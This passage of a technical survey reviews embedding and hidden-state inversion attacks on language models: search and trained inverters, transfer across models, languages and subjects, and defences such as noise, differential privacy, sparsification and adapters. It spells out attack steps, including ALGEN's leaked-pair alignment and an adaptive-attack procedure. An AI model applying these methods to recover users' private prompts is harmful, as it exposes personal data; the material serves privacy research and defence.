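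The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study counts failures without dividing by how often each token occurs. "The", "and" and commas are among the most common tokens in English, so they would top the list even if every token failed at the same rate. Most words in running text also begin with a space, including names such as "Lisbon", so the figure of 417 doesn't separate function words from content words. The errors also aren't independent. They occurred in only about 149 of the 450 texts, an average of 3.6 per failed text, and the search relies on its earlier choices, so one wrong "the" can cause errors in the tokens after it.

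Crowding alone also can't explain the failures. The search tested up to 2,000 nearby entries at each position, so a few close neighbours shouldn't have kept it from finding the right token. Either more than 2,000 entries were closer, or the search accepted a neighbour that produced almost the same hidden state. When the researchers doubled the number of steps and tested 10,000 candidates, the share of texts recovered exactly rose from 66.9% to 97.5%. They changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show which setting was the problem.

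A trained inverter rarely misses words like "the", because its decoding model can predict them from the rest of the sentence. The search has no language prior, so it gets no help with common words but also isn't biased towards common names. The search's errors matter less to an attacker, because a reader can fill in a missing "of" but not a missing surname.

### Stray tokens from other languages

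The lack of a language prior also explains the foreign tokens that Dong and colleagues' searches returned, such as "två017" for the date "2/2/2017". "Två" is Swedish for "two", so the search may have ended near the right meaning in the wrong language. The method does not favour an English token over a Swedish one whose embedding is slightly closer.

The choice of search directions can also favour certain words. If Token Basis Selection uses the directions taken directly from the decomposition of the embedding matrix, some groups of tokens have much larger coordinates than others, and Dong and colleagues describe this choice as biased towards those groups. By default they use the transposed matrix of directions, which keeps the largest coordinates near 0.1.

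A search can also detect its own errors. Słowikowski and Majewski feed each chosen token through the model and add up the differences between the resulting hidden states and the observed ones. This total jumps at the first wrong token, and by the end of a text it is about ten orders of magnitude larger for a failed recovery than for a perfect one.

### Code, rare strings and personal data

Search methods and trained inverters should differ most on strings that no language model could predict. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that a search may recover random passwords more easily than ordinary prose, but they didn't test this. The search by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered random tokens faster than normal text, which offers some support. The trained inverter vec2text showed the opposite trend, recovering far more of the easy passwords than of the hard ones.

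Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter also scored far lower on programming problems than on counselling questions, but their best searches recovered over 90% of the tokens in both.

An inverter may also fail to recover personal details because its training data lacked them. Zhao and colleagues replaced every user handle in their training tweets with the same placeholder. An inverter trained on those tweets never had to recover a handle, so its failure to do so would be weak evidence that the target model's vectors don't encode handles.

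### What each method can show about the model

When a method recovers a detail that it couldn't have guessed, the vector must contain that detail. For example, UAV recovered the patient's sex every time from layer-31 vectors, while guessing would be right 70% of the time. AVPO's inverter, which used vectors from the same layer, scored 0.96 before DPO but did no better than guessing afterward. A fact missing from a reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the model has dropped it.

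Decoders trained to answer questions are useful for facts a researcher already knows to ask about, as long as there is a baseline score for comparison. A decoder that gives a name every time can't show whether the vector contains one. Some correct names may also be luck, because "Smith" is an obvious guess and at least one test sentence is about a Mr. Smith. An inverter needs no question, which helps a researcher who doesn't know what to look for, but its output reflects patterns in its training texts as well as the vector's contents.

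A successful search proves that all the vectors together determine the text, as theory already predicts for exact vectors, but not that the model uses the information. The search's failures on "the" reflect the embedding matrix and the search settings, since a wider search recovered most of those tokens from the same kind of hidden states.

Decoders sometimes agree on details that aren't in the text. For a patient called Mrs Wicks, AVPO after DPO wrote "GD", UAV wrote "Mrs. GD", and the other two decoders wrote "Mrs. G". Zhao and colleagues take this to suggest that the letters can be decoded from the vector. For the 17-year-old with chest pain, activation oracles and LatentQA agreed on a fever of 38.5°C. But all four decoders trained on the same collection of texts and, in this test, were adapted from the same Llama model. They may therefore share the same guesses, which makes their agreement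 weaker evidence that a detail comes from the vector.

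## Tests on unfamiliar models, layers, languages and subjects

An inverter's decoding model can be much smaller than the target model and come from a different developer, as long as the adapter trains on the target's hidden states. An inverter usually does much worse on a model, language or subject it never trained on. Much of the evidence for this comes from sentence embeddings, which are probably easier to translate between models than hidden states are.

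### Decoding models unlike the target

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues gave the same last-token vectors from layer 10 of Mistral-7B to five decoding models. They trained a new adapter for each decoding model and tested it on 16-token Wikipedia passages.

| Decoding model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
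| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

They conclude that the decoding model's family matters more than its size. But the table covers only two families, and the Qwen adapters trained for five passes over the data, compared with three for Llama. The 14B and 32B Qwen runs also raised the learning rate more slowly at the start, and the 32B run used a higher peak rate and about twice the batch size. The 72B run matched the Llama runs on those other settings and came closest to their scores. The weaker Qwen results may therefore come from the settings.

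Using the target as its own decoding model didn't help either. Llama-3.2-3B reconstructed text from its own vectors with a ROUGE-1 of 0.46, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.45 on the same vectors. This makes sense because the adapter's output enters the decoding model at the bottom, where embeddings normally go, so the adapter has to translate the tenth-layer states in both cases.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* compared self-decoding with decoding by a small outside model, Qwen3-4B. Each score is the average of the gist and detail scores at the inverter's best layer.

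| Target model | Decoding model | Before DPO | After 1 round | Best round | Heavy repetition in best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 | 0.284 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Itself | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 | 0.555 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 | 0.303 |

Before DPO, each target decoded its own hidden states better than Qwen3-4B did, and Qwen3-4B overtook them only in the later rounds. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a good decoding model doesn't have to match the target. The reversal may also reflect the scoring, because Qwen3-32B both answered the questions and graded the answers, and it may use text from a smaller Qwen model more easily. Even so, a typical run of DPO training took only 1.9 GPU-hours with Qwen3-4B, compared with 13 when Mistral did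 the decoding.

Both studies trained the adapter on vectors from the same target model and layer as the test vectors. An attacker can therefore decode with a small public model, but these experiments don't show that this works without examples from the target model.

### One decoder for several targets

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, tried to reuse more of the inverter. They first train an adapter to reconstruct a text from one hidden state while the decoding model stays frozen, so this stage produces an ordinary single-vector inverter. They then train the adapter and a LoRA on the decoding model to answer questions about the text. For each new target, they keep the decoding model and its LoRA fixed and train only a new adapter from scratch.

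The ROUGE-L scores here compare answers with reference answers and do not measure reconstruction. On hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.274 when Qwen3-4B's LoRA had been trained on Llama's vectors and 0.257 when it had been trained on Qwen's. On hidden states from Qwen3-4B, the LoRA trained on Llama's vectors scored slightly higher than the one trained on Qwen's, at 0.260 against 0.254. *Patchscopes*, which needs no training, scored about 0.07 on hidden states from either model.

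In a control experiment, the researchers kept the LoRA but removed the adapter's output. The model still did fairly well on classification questions, but much worse on questions about facts and gist. The LoRA, which is the part that transfers between targets, seems to hold mostly the skill of answering such questions, while the adapter reads the vector.

With Qwen3-4B as the shared decoding model, ROUGE-L was between 0.266 and 0.299 for four targets from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. The largest target, Yi-1.5-34B, had the highest score. Larger decoding models also helped, unlike in *Rep2Text*, possibly because answering questions uses more of a model's general ability than copying out a text does. On Llama's layer-27 vectors, token F1 rose from 0.250 with Qwen3-0.6B to 0.309 with Qwen3-14B.

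A shared decoding model also saves computation. Training with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, instead of using the 12-billion-parameter target as its own decoder, reduced the two stages from 7.1 and 26.5 GPU-hours per pass to 2.7 and 11.6. But every new target and every new layer still needs its own adapter.

### Imitating a model that the attacker cannot query

Nothing makes two separately trained models represent "Lisbon" by the same direction in their vectors, or even use vectors of the same width. An inverter trained on one model therefore can't reconstruct text from another's vectors unless the two models are closely related. Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter, trained on Llama-3.1, also worked on Llama-3.

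Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, studied an attacker who has 8,000 leaked pairs of texts and sentence embeddings but can't submit new texts to the embedding model. Their attack trains a surrogate, a public embedding model followed by a small adapter, to imitate the hidden one. If $E_P$ holds the real embeddings of a batch of $N$ texts and $E_S$ the surrogate's, the surrogate minimises

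$$\mathrm{MSE}(E_P, E_S) + \frac{1}{N^2}\lVert Q_P - Q_S\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the embeddings. In the second, $Q_P$ and $Q_S$ are tables of the cosine similarity between every two texts in the batch, so the surrogate also has to reproduce the hidden model's similarities between texts. A third component, a classifier, is trained to distinguish the surrogate's embeddings from real ones, and the surrogate is trained to make it misclassify them. The attacker can then embed any amount of public text with the surrogate and train a decoder on the result.

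On question-answer texts from Wikipedia, embedded with OpenAI's ada-002, a decoder trained only on the leaked pairs reached a ROUGE-L of 0.143, and the surrogate raised this to 0.223. On news, the surrogate raised ROUGE-L from 0.061 to 0.127, but the reconstructions remained poor on both. The surrogate helped most when the attacker had little data. With 500 leaked pairs from SBERT, another public embedding model, the full method raised ROUGE-L from 0.062 to 0.137. With 8,000 pairs, adding the classifier to the two imitation terms did not improve the score (0.193 with it and 0.198 without).

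### Aligning two models with a linear map

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, replaced the surrogate with a single matrix. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker takes a public encoder and trains a FLAN-T5 decoder to reconstruct texts from that encoder's sentence embeddings. This uses 150,000 public texts and takes about three hours on one GPU. It needs nothing from the victim.
2. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with the public encoder and fits a matrix $W$ that maps the victim's embeddings to these.
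3. The attacker multiplies each stolen embedding by $W$ and passes the result to the decoder.

Suppose there are $b$ leaked pairs. Let $E_V$ be the $b \times m$ matrix with one victim embedding per row, and $E_A$ the $b \times n$ matrix of the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. The best map in the least-squares sense minimises

$$\lVert E_V W - E_A\rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $E_V^\top E_V W = E_V^\top E_A$, and therefore

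$$W = (E_V^\top E_V)^{-1} E_V^\top E_A$$

This is a one-step calculation, with no training. But the inverse exists only if there are at least $m$ pairs. An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers, so with 1,000 pairs infinitely many maps fit the examples perfectly. The usual choice is then the smallest such map, which the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse gives:

$$W = E_V^\top (E_V E_V^\top)^{-1} E_A$$

The abstract of the *ALGEN* paper describes an attack with a single leaked pair as partially successful. The formula casts doubt on this. If the only pair is $(e_V, e_A)$, any other stolen embedding $u$ becomes

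$$uW = \frac{u \cdot e_V}{\lVert e_V\rVert^2}\, e_A$$

With one leaked pair, the decoder receives the same vector $e_A$ for every text, multiplied by a number. Its input can therefore indicate at most how similar the new text is to the leaked one. ROUGE-L was about 10 out of 100, compared with 7 for random embeddings, so most of that 10 probably comes from common words. With 30 pairs, the aligned vectors can vary in 30 directions, and ROUGE-L exceeded 20.

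With 1,000 pairs, the attack reached a ROUGE-L between 38 and 46 on six embedding models, including 41 on both ada-002 and OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large. The decoder scored only 54 on the embeddings it trained on, so most of the remaining error comes from the decoder rather than the map. Vec2text trained on only 1,000 pairs stayed below 20.

### Whether linear maps work on hidden states

Both attacks targeted sentence embeddings. Embedding models are all trained to place similar texts close together, which may give them similar geometry, while the middle layers of a language model are not trained to do this.

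Experiments that map one language model's hidden states to another's give mixed results. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted a linear map between the hidden states of a Llama and a Qwen model, using about 1.55 million pairs of vectors from exam questions, then generated answers by passing the mapped vectors through the second model's output matrix. The map worked only near the top of the models. Moving it one layer down barely changed accuracy when mapping Qwen to Llama (70% to 67%), but accuracy fell from 58% to zero when mapping Llama to Qwen. Both models have to represent the next word at the top, but further down they may organise their vectors in ways that no linear map can match.

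That test measures whether a mapped vector still predicts the right next word. An inverter has to recover the earlier words from the vector, and the map might be better or worse at preserving the information needed for that.

A close fit doesn't guarantee useful transfer either. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) trained a linear map whose output had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the second model's real hidden states. The map explained 88% of their variance, but using it to pass information from one model to the other still gave a negative result. The remaining error may hide the details that distinguish one text from another.

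*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* inverts next-token probabilities, which refer to words and so mean the same thing in every model. To apply an inverter trained on Llama 2 7B to a model with a different vocabulary, the method looks for a Llama hidden state whose next-token probabilities resemble the new model's, and gives the inverter that state's probabilities. The paper tests this on Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B Instruct. It attributes the limits of the transfer to the inverter learning features specific to Llama 2 7B, which help on that model and hurt on other models.

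### Other layers

*Rep2Text*, the Universal Activation Verbalizer and AVPO all train a separate adapter for each layer. The decoder in *InversionView* reads vectors from many places in a model, but it trains on vectors from all of them, so its results don't show whether an inverter works on a layer it wasn't trained on.

An inverter trained on one layer may also work on neighbouring layers. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the states at layers 10 and 11 of the same model share most of their content and the same directions. Layers further apart have less in common.

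Zhao and colleagues could test whether an adapter works on layers it wasn't trained on by running each of their six Llama-3.1-8B adapters on vectors from the other five layers. This would take 30 evaluation runs and no training. The layers are five apart, so a failure wouldn't show whether an adapter works one layer away.

### Other languages

Chen and colleagues also tested *ALGEN* across languages. They trained separate decoders on English, French, German and Spanish search passages and applied each to embeddings of texts in all four languages, with 1,000 leaked pairs. The table gives ROUGE-L out of 100 for embeddings from a T5 encoder. The last row shows how well each decoder does on the embeddings it trained on.

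| Decoder trained on | English texts | French texts | German texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.3 | 12.6 | 5.5 | 13.3 |
| French | 8.7 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 13.7 |
| German | 15.7 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 16.6 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 31.8 |
| Same language, no alignment needed | 54.5 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 54.0 |

Recovery falls by more than half when the language changes, except with the German decoder. That decoder does slightly better on the other three languages than on German, but it is weak even on German. The experiment did not measure how well guessing would do on these passages, so some of the scores in the low teens may come from names, numbers and words that the languages share.

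Word-overlap scores also miss some successful recoveries. One French passage describes an organic compound that contains only carbon, and its reconstruction was "a chemical compound composed of carbon". This would satisfy an attacker who reads English, but it shares almost no words with the original. Chen and colleagues translated the reconstructions into the victim's language and scored them again. This raised ROUGE-L by at most 4.5 points for the T5 encoder, so the language of the output explains only a small part of the loss.

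According to Chen and colleagues, 2024 studies by members of the same team used one to five million training samples to invert multilingual embeddings. Those studies found some languages more vulnerable than others, and the inverters often wrote English whatever the language of the input. *LAGO* (2025) extends the few-shot approach by linking languages in a network according to their similarity and fitting their alignments together. One version adds a penalty when the parameters for neighbouring languages differ, so a language with very few leaked pairs can benefit from data on similar languages. Both versions outperformed *ALGEN*, and the penalty version was more robust when leaked pairs were scarcest.

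For hidden states, the evidence is indirect. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares the hidden states of sentences and their translations, $s_i^l$ and $t_i^l$, with those of unrelated sentence pairs, $u_i^l$ and $v_i^l$, at each layer $l$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(s_i^l, t_i^l) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(u_i^l, v_i^l)$$

The difference was large in the middle layers and small near the input and the output. An inverter trained on English vectors from a middle layer might therefore recover the meaning of a French text, probably in English. It would be less likely to succeed at the last layer, where the vector is used to predict a French word. If so, transfer between languages would work best in the layers where linear maps between models fail.

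### Other subjects

The *Rep2Text* study used clinical text to test inverters trained only on Wikipedia. Qwen-2.5-32B condensed 2,500 patient notes into single sentences of at most 25 tokens. The researchers then inverted the last-token vectors with vec2text and with *Rep2Text*, which used Qwen-2.5-14B as its decoder.

| Target model | Inverter | ROUGE-1 | Token F1 | BERTScore | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
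| Mistral-7B | Rep2Text | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | vec2text, first guess | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rep2Text | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vec2text, first guess | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The ROUGE-1 of *Rep2Text* fell only slightly, from 0.41 on Wikipedia to 0.37 on clinical text for Mistral-7B, while vec2text's fell from 0.38 to 0.14. Fifty rounds of correction made vec2text slightly worse.

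For Mistral, however, the *Rep2Text* inverter's token F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and its topic score from 0.86 to 0.64. The gap between ROUGE-1 and token F1 may come from phrases like "35-year-old". Common ROUGE software splits them at the hyphens, so "year" and "old" match even when the age is wrong.

One test sentence describes a 35-year-old woman with abnormally heavy periods, fatigue and dark spots on her hands and neck. Vec2text's first guess described a man who was born and died in New York City, as a Wikipedia biography might. *Rep2Text* kept the clinical context, but Zhao and colleagues note that it can invent details such as an implausible body mass index. The sentence contains no name or date of birth, although the instructions for writing the summaries required both. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an attacker could identify a patient. AVPO's clinical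 test did require names, and its inverter recovered almost none.

Zhao and colleagues don't think the size of the decoding model explains the lead over vec2text, but they tested a small Llama model only on Wikipedia passages. Vec2text trains all of T5-base on Wikipedia, while *Rep2Text* leaves its much larger decoding model unchanged, with whatever it already learned about medicine. That knowledge may matter much more on patient notes than on Wikipedia. Running the small Llama model on the clinical sentences would help show whether the decoding model's size explains the lead there.

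The loss is milder for sentence embeddings. When Chen and colleagues trained *ALGEN*'s decoder on general web text and attacked English search passages, ROUGE-L was 19 to 26% lower than with a decoder trained on such passages. The aligned embeddings still had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.93 to the attacker's own, so the loss probably came from the decoder rather than the map. When Huang and colleagues replaced the surrogate attack's public training text with casual conversations, ROUGE-L fell from 0.193 to 0.180 on the Wikipedia questions and hardly changed on film reviews. However, the attacker still had 8,000 leaked pairs on the right subject.

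An attacker with some examples of the new material could also train the inverter further on them, but this may make it worse on the original material. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they extended the Universal Activation Verbalizer from classification and gist questions to questions about facts. Further training on the new questions alone raised BERTScore on facts from 0.143 to 0.366 but lowered it on the original questions from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on both kinds together raised the score on facts to 0.361 and left the score on the original questions at 0.314.

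## Tests of defences and what they cost

In split inference, a phone can alter its hidden states before sending them to the server to try to stop an inverter from recovering the prompt. The server's layers still have to work with the altered vectors, so a useful test measures both how much text an attacker still recovers and how much worse the model's answers become.

### Four simple defences against a T5 inverter

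Dong and colleagues tested four defences on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They tried to recover counselling prompts with the T5 inverter, which takes every token's vector as input. They measured the model's usefulness with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 0.25. Without a defence, the model scored 0.65 and the inverter reached a token F1 of 88.8 out of 100.

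Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes every hidden state. With 4-bit weights, MMLU fell to 0.62, while token F1 fell only to 88.6. Neither score fell with 8-bit weights.

Dropout sets each number in the hidden states to zero with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$ to keep the average the same. As $p$ rose, the model's MMLU score fell faster than the cosine similarity between originals and reconstructions. At $p = 0.7$ and above, the model was close to guessing, while similarity was still above 70 out of 100, down from 97. Similarity at that level doesn't show that the inverter recovered most of the text, since the same team's search attacks on counselling prompts scored 68 and 72 for similarity but only 31 and 43 for token F1.

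Gaussian noise added to the input embeddings spreads through every layer that runs on the phone. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.005 changed almost nothing. At 0.01, MMLU accuracy dropped below 0.4, while the reconstructions stayed almost as good as before. The inverter failed at 0.05 and 0.1, but at those levels the model's answers were also no better than chance.

The fourth defence adds Laplace noise to the hidden states. At a noise level that lowered MMLU scores only slightly, the inverter worked as well as it did without a defence. Token Basis Selection, the search method for inverting deep layers, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level tested.

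### What differential privacy guarantees

Dong and colleagues chose the Laplace noise to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about the input. Let $M$ be the random procedure that turns hidden states $h$ into what the server receives. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two possible inputs $h$ and $h'$ and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$P[M(h) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(h') \in S]$$

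This is the local version, for messages from one user. The original version compares two databases that differ in one person's record.

The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each number, with density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|z|/b}$. If the server receives $\tilde{h}$, the evidence for $h$ over $h'$ is

$$\log\frac{p(\tilde{h}\mid h)}{p(\tilde{h}\mid h')} = \sum_j \frac{|\tilde{h}_j - h'_j| - |\tilde{h}_j - h_j|}{b} \le \frac{\lVert h - h'\rVert_1}{b}$$

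A noise scale of $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$ therefore gives the guarantee, where the sensitivity $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance between two inputs.

The noise that hides a word also limits how well the server can use it. Suppose the prompt is either "Lisbon is the capital of" or "Vienna is the capital of", and $\varepsilon = 1$. An attacker who considers both equally likely can pick the right city at most $e/(1+e)$, or 73%, of the time. The server computes its next word from the same noisy vectors, so the inequality also applies to that word. "Portugal" must be at least 37% as probable after the Vienna prompt as after the Lisbon prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, the server can complete the sentence correctly at most 73% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 5$, both limits are 99.3%, so the guarantee offers hardly any protection.

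The mild loss in MMLU came at $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$. Dong and colleagues clip the hidden states to ±200, so $\Delta = 400$ and the noise scale is $b = \Delta/\varepsilon = 0.08$. (They print the scale as $\varepsilon/\Delta$, but recovery and MMLU both rose with $\varepsilon$, which fits $\Delta/\varepsilon$.) At this $\varepsilon$, the formal guarantee lets output probabilities differ between inputs by a factor of $e^{5000}$, which is no limit in practice. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise scale would be 400, twice the largest magnitude that clipping allows. The sensitivity seems to refer to one number, in which case the guarantee for a vector of 4,096 numbers is weaker still.

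A defence has to reduce usefulness only when it hides details that affect the answer. A patient's name rarely changes the answer to a medical question, so a defence could in principle hide it with little loss of usefulness. Adding equal noise to every number in the hidden states obscures relevant and irrelevant details alike. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ways to reduce this loss, such as varying the noise between layers or correcting the server's results on the user's device.

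### Sparsification and noise in split inference

Fan and colleagues tested activation sparsification, which zeroes the numbers in a hidden state with the smallest absolute values. They split Qwen3-8B after its fifth layer, zeroed half of each hidden state, and ran four attacks on general questions. They also tested PriPert, their own method for choosing which numbers to zero. The scores are averages of token precision and recall, out of 100.

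| Attack | No defence | Half zeroed by size | Half zeroed by PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (labelled A1) | 43.08 | 18.57 | 1.91 |
| Token Basis Selection | 88.32 | 81.97 | 44.92 |
| Search aided by a second language model | 98.48 | 95.57 | 46.11 |
| Fan and colleagues' own search | 99.52 | 96.61 | not reported |

A1, Luo and colleagues' classifier, is the only trained inverter in the table. Sparsification seems to hurt it most, lowering its score from 43 to 18.57, but this is weak evidence that sparsification stops trained inverters. The classifier recovered more than 90% of prompts' content in most of Luo and colleagues' own tests, so a score of 43 without any defence suggests it was poorly trained here. Fan and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained it on sparsified vectors.

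The paper tested Gaussian noise only against searches. At a noise level of 0.1, SipIt, the token-by-token search, fell from 99.69 to 90.63, and the paper's own search fell from 99.65 to 90.65. Each prompt was cut to a tenth of its length because SipIt is slow. The full prompts average 36 tokens, so most tests involved only three or four tokens.

GPT-4o rated the model's answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria to measure their usefulness. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the search still had a precision of 94.5 with noise of 0.1, while the average rating fell from 3.16 at the weakest noise to 2.64. Noise of 1 reduced precision to 3.6 and the rating to 0.54. At that noise level, Falcon3-1B's rating was 0.53, but the search still recovered tokens with a precision of 78.7.

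PriPert starts from the observation that an error in a hidden state can lead to a small or large error in the recovered embeddings, depending on its direction. If $\delta$ is the change to the hidden state and $\Delta z$ the resulting error in the attacker's input embeddings, the defence looks for

$$\arg\max_{\delta} \lVert \Delta z\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \mu$$

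where $\mu$ limits the size of the change. In the version that worked best, $\mu$ limits how many numbers PriPert zeroes. With half of them zeroed on Qwen3-0.6B, precision was 37.3, compared with 92.9 for ordinary sparsification, and the rating was higher, at 2.92 against 2.36. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a desktop graphics card, against 1.0 for ordinary sparsification, and a phone would take longer. Fan and colleagues estimate that protecting only names and rare terms would cut this to about 1.2 seconds.

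They also offer a proof that PriPert defeats nearest-token lookup if the embedding error exceeds half the distance to the closest other token. That doesn't follow. An error below that threshold guarantees a correct lookup, but a larger one can point away from every other token and leave the right one closest.

Their attack may also be too weak for this defence. They argue that it already adapts to PriPert because cosine distance ignores zeros. Zeroed positions do drop out of the dot product, but the attacker's candidate still has ordinary values there, which increase its vector length and lower its similarity, so even the true prompt no longer matches perfectly. An attacker can see which numbers are zero and could compare only the others, which PriPert leaves exact. In Qwen3-8B, that would be about 2,000 numbers per token.

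### Why the inverter has to train on defended vectors

A defence can look strong merely because the attacker's inverter was not trained on the vectors the defence produces. Suppose a phone multiplied every hidden state by −1. An inverter trained on ordinary hidden states would output nonsense, although the flipped vectors would contain exactly the same information. An inverter trained on the flipped vectors would work as well as the first did on ordinary ones.

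In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) added small networks to the model layers that run on the phone. Each network adds a learned correction $\delta(h)$ to the hidden state. The researchers trained the networks to lower the accuracy of a classifier that was trained at the same time to recover the tokens. That classifier's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a new classifier trained from scratch on the finished defence recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

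Their proof explains why. Suppose the correction never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, with $L < 1$. If two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ gave the same output, so that $h + \delta(h) = h' + \delta(h')$, then

$$\lVert h - h'\rVert = \lVert\delta(h') - \delta(h)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h - h'\rVert$$

The defence gives two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ the same output only if $h = h'$, so the defended vector contains as much information about the text as the original. The correction only made the vectors hard to read for the one classifier it was trained against.

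An adaptive test assumes that the attacker knows the defence and prepares for it. For a trained inverter, the procedure is:

1. Apply the finished defence to a large set of public texts, with fresh random noise for each if the defence uses noise.
2. Train a new inverter on these defended vectors, with enough data and a suitable design to do well on undefended ones.
3. Test it on new texts, and compare its score with that of an inverter that sees no vector at all.

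A search must instead apply the defence in its own forward pass or compare only the parts of the vector that the defence leaves intact.

Dong and colleagues don't report retraining their T5 inverter for each defence. Retraining could only strengthen their conclusion that the inverter works despite defences such as quantization. But a retrained inverter might still recover part of the text under defences that stopped theirs, such as strong noise on the input embeddings.

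Attackers can find it harder to adapt to a defence that relies on a secret. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) proposes MixGuard, which protects data during split fine-tuning by mixing representations with random matrices that only the client knows. In its adaptive tests, the attacker knows the method and trains an inverse model on mixtures made with other random matrices. The strongest version of the attack, which trains on a separate collection of texts for twice as many epochs, had limited success. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the attacker's simulated matrices and the ones applied to each sample. These tests cover fine-tuning, not ordinary use of a finished model.

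### Adapters that discard information

The remedy of Noorbakhsh and colleagues is to replace the hidden state instead of adding to it. After each of the phone's four layers, an adapter compresses every vector to 256 numbers and expands it again:

$$G(h) = \mathrm{LN}\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_{\mathrm{down}}\,h))\big)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ are trained matrices. The adapters train to minimise

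$$\lambda\,(-\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{attack}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{next}}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is the loss of a classifier that tries to read each token from its vector, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{next}}$ is the language model's loss on the next token. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on privacy. The classifier takes three training steps for each step of the adapters, so that it keeps up with them. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

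The table compares this with other defences on Llama-2-7B at $\lambda = 0.5$. Each cell gives the percentage of tokens that a newly trained classifier recovered, then the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. Lower is better for both.

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 / 32.9 | 85.1 / 17.3 | 94.7 / 10.0 |
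| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 76.4 / 46.0 | 68.7 / 21.4 | 89.4 / 12.3 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 17.2 / 2,537 | 26.7 / 4,222 | 56.2 / 903 |
| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 64.9 / 75.2 | 61.1 / 31.5 | 85.8 / 17.4 |
| Projection to 256 directions (PCA) | 87.2 / 46.5 | 82.6 / 26.5 | 94.6 / 12.1 |
| Adapters | 63.4 / 90.1 | 53.7 / 60.1 | 53.8 / 11.9 |

In their own comparison, Noorbakhsh and colleagues report scores of 50.8, 51.0 and 51.2 for the adapters, from the classifier that trained alongside them. The last row instead uses the new classifier's results, which the same paper reports elsewhere.

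With that correction, the adapters are clearly better than noise on legal cases only. On airline reviews, Laplace noise gave nearly the same protection with less damage to the model. On medical notes, the adapters lowered recovery by a further seven points, but perplexity was almost twice as high as with Laplace noise. The adapters add only 5.6 to 8.4% to total response time when the client is a small Nvidia Jetson board.

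The adapter's protection must come mostly from training against the classifier, so it may not hold against other kinds of inverter. The adapter's narrow middle can't explain the protection by itself. At 16 bits per number, its 256 numbers hold 4,096 bits, and identifying one of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens takes only 15. PCA also compresses each vector to 256 numbers, and the classifier still recovered 83 to 95% of the tokens. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also tested a search, which recovered less than the classifier. They did not test an inverter that processes all the vectors together and could use the surrounding words to infer missing tokens.

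They report that the adapters protect names, drugs and codes more than common words. In one airline review, the attacker recovered the airline's name, Air Austral, but turned the route code RUN-SEY into "LAX-G and". At $\lambda = 0.9$, they report that the attacker's accuracy is 54 to 58% for sensitive tokens and 88 to 99% for common ones. Overall accuracy must lie between the two, but nearly all their main results for that setting are below 54%, so the separate figures are hard to rely on.

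Moving the split deeper gave little protection and made the phone do more computation. On undefended medical notes, a newly trained classifier recovered 84.7% of tokens after layer 4 and 81.1% after layer 16.

### Eguard for sentence embeddings

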